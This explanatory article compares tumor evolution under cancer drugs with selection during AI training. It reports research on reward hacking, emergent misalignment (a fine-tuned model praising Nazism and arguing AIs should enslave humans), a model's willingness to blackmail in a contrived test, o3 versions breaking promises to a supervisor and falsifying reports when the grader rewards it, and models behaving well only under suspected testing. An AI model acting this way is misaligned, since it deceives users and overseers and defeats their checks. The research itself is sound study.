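Colorectal cancer provides evidence of several resistant lineages within one tumor. The antibodies cetuximab and panitumumab block EGFR, and tumors can become resistant to them through mutations in *RAS* genes or in the part of EGFR to which the antibodies bind. *Unveiling acquired resistance to anti-EGFR therapies in colorectal cancer* reports that different kinds of resistance can coexist in one patient's tumor. These are more likely to be in separate lineages than in the same cells, because a cell that is already resistant gains little from a second kind of resistance.

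These lineages may also differ in age. *Acquired RAS or EGFR mutations and duration of response to EGFR blockade* found subclonal *RAS* mutations in tumors before treatment, but no mutations in the antibody-binding part of EGFR. The EGFR mutations appeared later, mostly in patients whose tumors had shrunk more and stayed under control for longer. They may have arisen during treatment, or they may have been present from the start in a few dozen cells, far too few to detect.

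### Surviving without a mutation

Some cells survive a drug by changing state. For example, a cell that stops dividing can survive a drug that kills dividing cells. If the cell starts dividing again afterward, its descendants may be as sensitive to the drug as the original tumor was. The relapsed tumor could then contain the same subclones in the same proportions as before treatment, and sequencing would show no selection even though nearly all the cells had died.

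A protective state can also exist before treatment. *Tumor heterogeneity as a driver of drug resistance*, a May 2026 review, describes leukemia subclones in which open chromatin had made the genes *TIAM1* and *ZNF257* more active before therapy. A drug can select for such a state if cells inherit it reliably enough.

When a tumor responds to a drug again after a break, its cells may have returned to a sensitive state, or sensitive cells may have outgrown resistant ones. Tumor DNA in the blood can help distinguish the two. In *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026) describe CHRONOS, a colorectal cancer trial that used blood tests to identify patients whose resistant clones had declined during a break from EGFR antibodies. The mix of lineages had changed in these patients, and some of them then responded to panitumumab again.

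### Keeping sensitive cells alive

Doctors usually give a cancer drug at the highest dose the patient can tolerate, for as long as it works. If the cancer is incurable and resistant cells are already present, this may kill the sensitive cells that compete with them. In *adaptive therapy*, which Robert Gatenby and colleagues proposed in 2009, the doctor instead stops the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. These cells multiply during the break and hold back the resistant ones, and the doctor restarts the drug when the tumor has regrown.

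The table uses the equation above to show why the timing matters. It gives the growth rate of 100 resistant cells as a percentage of its maximum, with *K* again at 10,000. A negative number means the resistant cells decline.

| Sensitive cells remaining | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 | *α* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (before treatment) | 39% | −21% | −261% |
| 3,000 (drug stopped at half) | 69% | 39% | −81% |
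| 300 (drug continued) | 96% | 93% | 81% |

If *α* is 6, stopping the drug at half keeps the resistant cells declining, while continuing it lets them grow at nearly full speed. If *α* is 1, the resistant cells grow in every row, and adaptive therapy can only slow them.

Adaptive therapy works best if resistant cells do worse than sensitive ones when there is no drug. *A Systematic Review of Evidence for the Cost of Therapeutic Resistance* (Kane, Mestas and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 experiments in which the two types competed without treatment. Resistant cells lost 32 (about two-thirds), won 13 and tied 2. The result depended on how the cells resisted the drug. Those that did so by changing their metabolism were at a disadvantage in only two of six experiments. The 47 experiments come from only 22 papers and mostly used laboratory cell lines, so two-thirds isn't a good estimate of the share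 of patients whose resistant cells are at a disadvantage without the drug.

Reversible states are another complication because, as Wu and colleagues note, the strategy requires drug-tolerant cells to become sensitive again quickly during treatment breaks. The strategy also keeps a large population of cancer cells dividing. Each time a billion-cell tumor shrinks by half and regrows, its cells divide at least half a billion times, enough to create five more resistant lineages at the rate assumed earlier. In *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*, Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues (2025) list new metastases and severe symptoms among the other risks of leaving more of the tumor in place.

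### The prostate cancer trial

The best-known test, at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, involved patients whose metastatic prostate cancer was growing even though treatment had reduced their testosterone to very low levels. They took abiraterone, which blocks an enzyme that some of these tumors use to make their own testosterone. Doctors tracked the cancer through PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. They stopped abiraterone when a patient's PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

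In the 2022 results, Zhang and colleagues compared 17 men on this schedule with 16 men at the same center who had taken abiraterone continuously:

| | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression on scans | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median overall survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |

The adaptive group spent an average of 46% of the trial off abiraterone. Their risk of death was 0.41 times that of the other group (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). After more than four years, four men were still cycling on and off the drug and their cancer had not progressed.

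The researchers did not randomize the patients. They drew the continuous group from medical records of men who had been eligible but chose standard treatment. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticized the first report, which covered 11 adaptive patients, for omitting factors that predict survival, such as hemoglobin and the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. That report had also compared the 11 patients with 546 men from an earlier trial. All 11 had responded to abiraterone before enrolling, while the 546 had not yet taken it, so the comparison favored the adaptive group.

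Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues conceded in *Response to Mistry* (2021) that these were "imperfect controls". Their figures showed that the two Moffitt groups had similar PSA levels, tumor grades and sites of metastasis, and all 16 men in the continuous group had also responded to abiraterone. But the center had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in that group, and the men who chose the experimental schedule may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

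Another problem is that the trial counted progression only if it happened while a man was taking abiraterone. A man whose cancer progressed on scans during a break could restart the drug and stay in the trial, whereas the first progression always counted for men on continuous treatment. This makes the difference in time to progression hard to interpret. Overall survival doesn't depend on how progression is defined, so it is the more persuasive result, although it comes from only 33 men.

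Zhang and colleagues also fitted their model to the patients' PSA levels and estimated that *α* was about 6, compared with the 2 they had assumed when planning the trial. Their simulations suggest that most of the men who progressed had been overtreated. Doctors waited for scans before stopping the drug, and some patients' PSA fell below 10% of its original level. Overtreatment is a useful hypothesis for the next trial, but PSA shows roughly how many cancer cells there are, not how many are resistant. The researchers inferred the competition from the model rather than observing it.

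Earlier trials of treatment breaks gave mixed results. In prostate cancer that still responded to testosterone suppression, intermittent treatment was no better than continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues blame the eight months of continuous treatment that came first, which killed nearly all the sensitive cells in their simulations. *Adaptive therapy achieves long-term control of chemotherapy resistance* attributes disappointing results in melanoma and kidney cancer to fixed schedules that ignored each patient's response. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after the results were known.

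### Randomized trials

The Moffitt team had planned a randomized trial, but the standard treatment changed when doctors began to prescribe abiraterone at an earlier stage of the disease. Other groups have since started two randomized trials.

ANZadapt randomly assigns men with the same stage of prostate cancer to adaptive or continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone* gives a planned enrollment of 168. The trial is in follow-up, according to the *ANZadapt* page of ANZUP, the group that leads it in Australia and New Zealand.

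ACTOv tests adaptive doses of the chemotherapy drug carboplatin in women whose ovarian cancer has returned. Anticancer Fund's *First patients for trial that investigates adaptive treatment for ovarian cancer* describes a plan to enroll 80 women at nine British hospitals and give half of the women the standard dose. Doctors adjust the other women's treatment according to their level of CA125, a protein in the blood. Recruitment was due to end on November 30, 2026, according to Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy*.

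## Does the comparison with cancer hold for a trained neural network?

The comparison holds only partly. Training makes well-rewarded behaviors more common, and in the simplest case the same equation describes this process and the spread of a fitter subclone through a tumor. But a tumor consists of billions of cells that reproduce separately, while a neural network has a single set of numbers that training adjusts together.

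Those numbers are the network's *weights*, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. In *gradient descent*, software measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Repeating this on a vast amount of text produces a language model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Misalignment* is a trained system's tendency to act on aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend.

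### A rogue part or a rogue whole?

AI researchers tend to compare training with evolution in general rather than with cancer. An influential example is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the training objective. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people pursue aims of their own, and some decide not to have children. In this comparison, evolution stands for the training process and a whole person for the trained model.

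A cancer is a part of the body that escapes the control of the rest. Hubinger and colleagues warn against thinking of a mesa-optimizer in this way. They write that it is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, "not some emergent subagent inside that neural network". They are also cautious about their comparison with evolution, writing that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They assume that a model which searches will have a coherent objective, but concede that this needs further work.

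The subclones within a tumor differ and compete, and healthy tissue is full of mutant clones that never become dangerous. Calling a misaligned AI a cancer tends to obscure this by suggesting one uniform enemy inside a healthy body. Even if the comparison held perfectly, it would not imply a single hidden adversary.

"Selfish" genes, which spread by getting themselves copied even when they harm the organism, are no better a comparison than cancer, because a group of weights cannot copy itself into the rest of the network.

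### What varies, and what gets passed on

| | Tumor | Network in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What varies? | The DNA and heritable states of billions of cells | The model's possible answers and the computations behind them |
| What reproduces? | Each cell | Nothing inside the network, though developers can copy the whole |
| What carries over to the next round? | A nearly unchanged genome in each surviving cell | One set of weights, any of which may have changed |
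| What competes, and for what? | Lineages, for space and nutrients | Answers, for probability |
| What determines success? | The cell's surroundings, including any drug | A reward that developers choose |

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, borrows a definition of a *cognitive pattern* as a computation within an AI that influences its actions. Such patterns can gain or lose influence through selection, but they are harder to count than cells because there is no agreed way to decide where one pattern ends and another begins.

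The instances of a model are closer to a reproducing population than the parts of its network are. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of one model, carry the rewarded ones into the next round and drop the rest. Customers and platforms similarly give more work to an instance that did well and cut off one that broke a rule. This selection acts on whole instances, so it is more like selection among organisms than among the cells of one body.

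Models can also pass traits to other models. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train a model to imitate example answers, which another model, the teacher, may have written. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two "hereditary traits" of Google's Gemini largely to its teacher. The traits were confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Replacing the teacher's answers to some small sets of prompts with another teacher's answers removed these traits, but deleting those prompts did not. Presumably the remaining examples also carried traces of the traits. Unlike a daughter cell, which inherits a whole genome, a student model inherits only what it picks up from the examples.

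The last row of the table may show the biggest difference. Reinforcement learning is more like selective breeding because developers choose the reward, whereas nobody chooses what makes a cancer cell successful. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

### The closest match

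A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. One can therefore treat its strategies for a task as a population whose shares add up to 100%. Suppose each strategy has its own adjustable score and training uses a method called *natural policy gradient*. The probability *p* of a strategy then changes at the rate

*p* × (reward − average reward).

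This is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary theory, with reward in place of a lineage's growth rate. A strategy spreads if its reward is above the current average and declines if its reward is below it.

The research group Geodesic gives an example that fits the equation well. A model can honestly complete 80% of its tasks, but it can also use a hack, a trick that earns the reward without doing the work, and the hack always succeeds. The average reward is 0.8 for honest attempts and 1.0 for the hack. If the hack starts at 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, and they grow by a factor of e^(0.2*t*) after *t* units of time. The hack reaches half when

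e^(0.2*t*) = 99, so *t* = ln(99)/0.2 ≈ 23.

After another 23 units it has 99%. Lineage B in the first section, with its 5% advantage, follows the same S-shaped curve and takes about 94 generations to go from 1% to 50%. The length of a unit of training time depends on how far each step moves the weights.

Biologists have also compared natural selection to learning. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes selection as a process through which a population gains information about its environment. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses the idea of an "evolution advantage" to study how reinforcement learning can make a model abandon some of its strategies, a loss that resembles a selective sweep.

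### A head start counts for more than in a tumor

The match is already looser for ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to the methods developers use on language models. In Geodesic's toy model of this method, each step changes a strategy's score by its probability *p* times its advantage over the average. The replicator equation holds only if scores change by the advantage alone, so the factor of *p* slows the growth of rare strategies.

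In the example with the hack, starting at 10% instead of 1% roughly halves the wait under the replicator equation, from 23 units to 11. Under ordinary policy gradient it cuts the wait to about an eighth, from 270 units to 33. (Only the ratios are comparable, because the two methods' units differ.)

The contrast is sharper when two strategies earn the same reward. Suppose A starts at 20%, B at 10%, and the remaining 70% of attempts fail and earn nothing. This is what each method gives once failures have fallen to 1%:

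| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 66% | 33% |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 92.5% | 6.5% |

Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect. Two equally fit subclones in a well-mixed tumor do not show it. Drift can change their ratio, but it is as likely to increase the smaller one's share as the larger one's.

Training has a form of drift because it uses a limited number of sampled attempts. If a model makes eight attempts at a task, a strategy with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing among them. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point ended with different strategies, depending on what the first few steps sampled. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that analyses based on the replicator equation often average out these random effects.

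Unlike a dead cell lineage, a strategy that goes unsampled is not extinct. In Geodesic's model, every strategy keeps some probability, however small. When the hack started out rare enough, the model learned the honest solution first, but longer training still shifted it to the hack.

Starting conditions matter most when two motives earn the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would earn full reward as long as the doors stay red. Geodesic models this with an aligned and a misaligned cognitive pattern that act identically in training and differently elsewhere. The pattern that was more common at the start came to dominate. All the runs looked the same during training, but only the one that had started mostly aligned behaved well in the new situation.

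The counterpart in a tumor is a resistance mutation that does not affect growth until drug treatment begins. Geodesic stresses that the toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. They cover a single task, and the exact dynamics depend on how the model turns scores into probabilities.

### Traits that hitchhike

Reward can also spread a trait that contributes nothing to it. Just as passengers spread along with a driver, training reinforces an answer together with everything in it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track this with the *Price equation*, which George Price devised in 1970 to describe natural selection. When the way of scoring a trait stays fixed, the equation is

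change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, trait),

where *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability, and the covariance measures how far *ω* and the trait rise together.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are wordy, so 50% are wordy overall. If a training step raises the share of correct answers to 60%, then *ω* is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, and the share of wordy answers rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The share rises even though the reward did not depend on length, and the increase of 0.02 equals the covariance between *ω* and wordiness.

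Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing a wrong suggestion had almost no effect on the answers. The sum of the covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

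It is debatable whether following suggestions was a hitchhiker here. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing. In cancer terms, that is closer to a driver than a passenger. The researchers' simpler simulation is a clearer example of hitchhiking, because the trait that spread had no effect on reward and was only more common among good answers.

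The close fit is weak evidence that training resembles natural selection, because the Price equation follows from the definition of *ω* and so holds for any process that changes proportions. The experiments mainly show that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from samples. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

### One set of weights

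These equations track probabilities and don't require the strategies to be separate inside the network. In a real network, strategies share many of the same weights, so a change that strengthens one can also strengthen or weaken another that received no reward.

Suppose the log odds that a network flatters are *w*₁ + *w*₂ when it reviews essays and *w*₂ + *w*₃ when it gives medical advice. Training that rewards flattery on essays raises *w*₁ and *w*₂ by 1 each. Because both tasks use *w*₂, a 1% rate of flattery in medical advice rises to about 2.7%, although training included no medical questions. In a tumor, by contrast, the success of one subclone doesn't give its mutation to the cells of another.

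Shared weights also remove the main cause of clonal interference. Cancer cells can't combine driver mutations from separate lineages, but one training step can combine lessons from many tasks in the same weights. However, a network trained on a new task alone often loses what it had learned before. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, explain this loss by treating gradient descent as selection from the random patterns in the initial weights. They argue that this selection happens only once, because training can't add new variation without disturbing what the network has already learned. A gradient in a new direction affects the entire network, whereas a new mutation in a tumor changes only one cell.

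Inheritance is less reliable for the same reason. A mutation keeps its place in the genome from one generation to the next, but an update can change how a network represents a concept. The full Price equation has a second term for such changes. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a language model and made this term zero by training only the layers after the one they were measuring. Their estimates then had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed changes, but they concede that freezing part of a model may be impractical in realistic training.

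### Does varied training favor reward-seeking?

Sharing may favor strategies that work on many tasks. *Physics of RL*, a post on an AI safety forum, explores this with a toy model of *reward-seeking*, in which an AI habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. An AI can also earn high reward without this reasoning, by learning what works on each task.

The toy model sorts every attempt into one of these two types. Each type has its own skill, which improves faster the more often the model uses it, and practice on one task partly carries over to others. If practice on one task is worth a tenth as much on every other, then with 100 tasks a reward-seeking habit improves on each task 10.9 times (1 + 99 × 0.1) as fast as it would from that task alone, while a trick that works on only one task gains nothing from practice on the others.

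The simulations suggest that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied, if it earns more reward on average at the start and transfers at least as well as the direct skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it takes to become dominant. This relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

The result depends heavily on these conditions. The model also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help attempts that involve reward-seeking, which the post calls probably unrealistic. A reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favor general skills of every kind, and whether it favors reward-seeking would depend on how much reward-seeking helps.

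The next step is to measure these pressures in real training. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several reinforcement learning setups. Such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which so far have been mostly qualitative. The aim is to identify which pressures make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can change those pressures.

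## Is misalignment in trained models one thing or many?

Misalignment in current models seems to be partly one thing and partly many. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad example can make it misbehave on many unrelated topics, which suggests a common cause, but the mix of misbehaviors varies with the training data. Researchers have not found a model with one stable goal of its own, and the closest they have measured is a growing readiness to do whatever earns a good score.

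### Four possibilities

Suppose an AI agent that does a company's accounts falsifies an expense report. There are at least four explanations:

- **One optimizer with a stable goal.** The agent wants something, such as a larger budget for itself, and falsifying the report helps it get that. The mesa-optimizer of the previous section could be like this.
- **One shared disposition without such a goal.** The agent has become generally reckless, so it also gives dangerous medical advice, but it isn't working toward anything.
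- **Several partial deviations.** It has learned to fudge numbers in accounting and, separately, to flatter people who show it their essays.
- **Inconsistent error.** It made a mess of this report and would probably file an honest one if it tried again.

Different tests separate these explanations:

| | Repeat the same task | Block the usual method | Train away one misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
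| One optimizer | Same outcome, perhaps by other steps | It finds another route to that outcome | Others persist if they serve the goal |
| One shared disposition | Similar misbehavior | No search for another route | Others decline too |
| Several partial deviations | Similar misbehavior on the affected tasks | No search for another route | Others persist |
| Inconsistent error | A different result | No pattern | There is no consistent habit to remove |

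A model can also combine several of these. The optimizer is the hardest to rule out, because one that understood its situation might behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

### Insecure code and enslaved humans

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior in a language model that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. For example, it praised Nazi ideology or argued that AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate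 of misaligned answers was about 50%.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers selected. On a broader set of 48, the rate was 6% (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

The broad misbehavior did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the answers. They call the behavior "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", which counts against the optimizer explanation. But most of their tests were single questions, and a model has little opportunity to pursue a goal in one answer.

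### The case for a shared cause

Each layer of a model represents text as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, then subtract the aligned average from the misaligned one. The result is a *direction* in which the model's internal state shifts when it gives misaligned answers. Researchers compare the directions from two models using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

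Soligo and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 for models fine-tuned on different harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the similarities were mostly above 0.8. Soligo's team also suppressed misbehavior in one model using the direction from another.

Similar directions might still come from different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then ranked 368 *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how far each pushed the model in its misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such head would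 be below one in a thousand.

The researchers then replaced the output of each model's own top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After resetting its top five heads | After resetting random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |

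These heads clearly matter, though the medical model kept more than half of its misbehavior without them. The evidence that the three models share a cause is less clear. All three started as the same model, which may rely on these heads for many kinds of advice. The team also used the same pairs of answers, written by the medical model, to estimate all three directions, which could make the models look more alike than they are. The percentages come from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

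Nadaf's evidence is stronger because it comes from a model not yet made misaligned. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal state had to come from how it represented the speaker. In four unrelated subjects, including code, the differences lay in much the same few directions.

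Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while blocking those directions. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Training on four kinds of bad data also caused more broad misbehavior than training on the same amount of one kind, as one would expect if all four strengthened the same thing.

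The fall to zero is less impressive than it sounds, because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so it may have learned very little. Adding the directions is more informative. It shows that a general notion of a reckless speaker, already present in the model, is enough to cause broad misalignment, though not that harmful training always works through that notion.

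### The case against

The models trained on medical, financial and sports advice are all misaligned, but they were also all trained on data in which someone asks for advice and gets a bad answer. Comparing only these models is a bit like taking three biopsies from the same side of a tumor, where a mutation can be in every sample and still not be truncal.

Li and colleagues took a more distant sample by including models trained on insecure code. The first three rows below are for one model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and the last is for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

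| Training data compared | Average similarity of directions |
|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The last row shows the effect of format alone, because the advice was equally bad in both versions. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also cut the rate of misaligned answers after training by about half on average.

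The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misaligned direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If both models misbehaved because of one shared direction, removing either model's direction should have lowered the rate. This is the best evidence against a single cause, although it comes from only one pair of models and the rates are low.

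Li and colleagues also found that they could predict which questions would lead a model to misbehave. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 questions was to the training data in the model's internal representation. After the training, the model generally gave worse answers to the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misbehavior as broad but uneven. Betley's team found more of it when a question had the same format as the training examples.

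Unevenness alone doesn't rule out a shared disposition, since a reckless model might be more reckless in familiar situations. Li's results also don't necessarily contradict Nadaf's, because Nadaf measured how an untouched model represents a reckless speaker, while Li and colleagues measured what training had changed in models. Even if a model has one general notion of recklessness, training on insecure code could change its behavior mostly in some other way.

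Some of the evidence that misalignment is one thing may also be weaker than it first appeared. If a little good data could quickly undo emergent misalignment, that would suggest one mechanism controls it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to sharply reduce the misaligned answers and make the model resist the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

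Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the model's weights. In these experiments, the turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in the later ones, so it is not a reliable sign of misbehavior. This weakens one argument that misalignment has a single cause, but the results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and don't show that it has several.

### Same score, different faults

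Most studies of emergent misalignment report one number, the share of answers that a second language model judges misaligned. That number can hide whether a model has a general disposition to misbehave or a few separate faults. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead measured eight misbehaviors, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets, for 104 fine-tuned models in total, and excluded test questions on the subject of the training data.

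Each change was scored from 0 (no more misbehavior than before) to 1 (the model misbehaved every time). Among pairs of models with the same overall rate on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one misbehavior. Google's Gemma-4-31B is an example of a partial deviation. Its average change for deception was 0.425, but no other misbehavior rose by more than 0.07.

Two features of the study probably exaggerate the differences. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the variation may be luck. The score also magnifies changes in behavior that was already common, because it divides the increase by the largest increase possible. If a model already deceives 60% of the time, a rise of eight percentage points counts as 0.20. The original models had deception rates of 46 to 70%, and deception accounted for most of the largest disagreements.

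Still, the eight faults seem at least partly related, since the single overall rate explained about 60% of the variation in the eight-part profiles. A shared disposition would produce this pattern, but so would training that strengthened several separate faults at once. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to remove one fault and see whether the others declined.

### How much of the error is random?

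All the explanations so far assume that a model misbehaves in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far that is true of its mistakes. They split a model's error into *bias*, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and *variance*, the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance.

They define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error.

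For example, suppose the owner of a building wants it at 20 °C. One AI sets the heating to 25 °C every day. Its squared error is 25, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. Another AI sets the heating to 15 °C on half the days and 25 °C on the rest. Its squared error is also 25, but its average is 20 °C, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

The researchers applied this to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

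Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer ones were clearly more incoherent, even though their accuracy was about the same.

The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their systematic error (bias) shrank faster than their inconsistency (variance).

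Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may fail more often through something like an industrial accident than through steady pursuit of the wrong goal. This conclusion goes further than their data. Critics object that variance doesn't measure competing goals. In the heating example, the AI that alternates between 15 and 25 °C might have two aims, saving fuel and keeping tenants warm, and act on each in turn, or it might have no aims and a faulty sensor. Its incoherence is 1 in both cases. If it had the two aims and compromised on 18 °C every day, its incoherence would be 0, although the aims would still conflict.

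A single stable goal can also produce variance, as when a good poker player deliberately varies how often to bluff. Incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. Over thousands of decisions, random errors largely cancel out while a small bias adds up, so a mostly incoherent model can still do consistent harm.

The choice of tasks limits the conclusion too. Most had a known right answer, and if a model always gets a physics question wrong, the cause is probably missing knowledge rather than misaligned goals. In a plain-language summary, revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent" and acknowledge that their method reveals little about hidden or open-ended goals. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The finding about longer reasoning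 is solid, but it concerns how mistakes vary, not how many goals a model has.

### A growing interest in the grader

The best evidence for a more unified disposition comes from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run that included no safety training. They measured reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader (the program that scores its work) will reward.

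A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically when the users and the grader favor the same behavior, so the researchers put the two in conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that described the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish their coding task only by using it.

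| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference also widened in a test that tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports.

The team first tried the method on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, before turning to honesty. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional European law. Training changed their choices much less when two of those other authorities conflicted, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The trend was clear in only two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

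Separate faults or random errors would not easily explain why one belief influences promises, reports and punctuation. The late model's behavior is also closer to having a goal than emergent misalignment is, because it changed direction when the model's belief about the reward changed. But the experiment doesn't show that the model makes long-term plans to get reward, or that it would look for another route if someone blocked the first.

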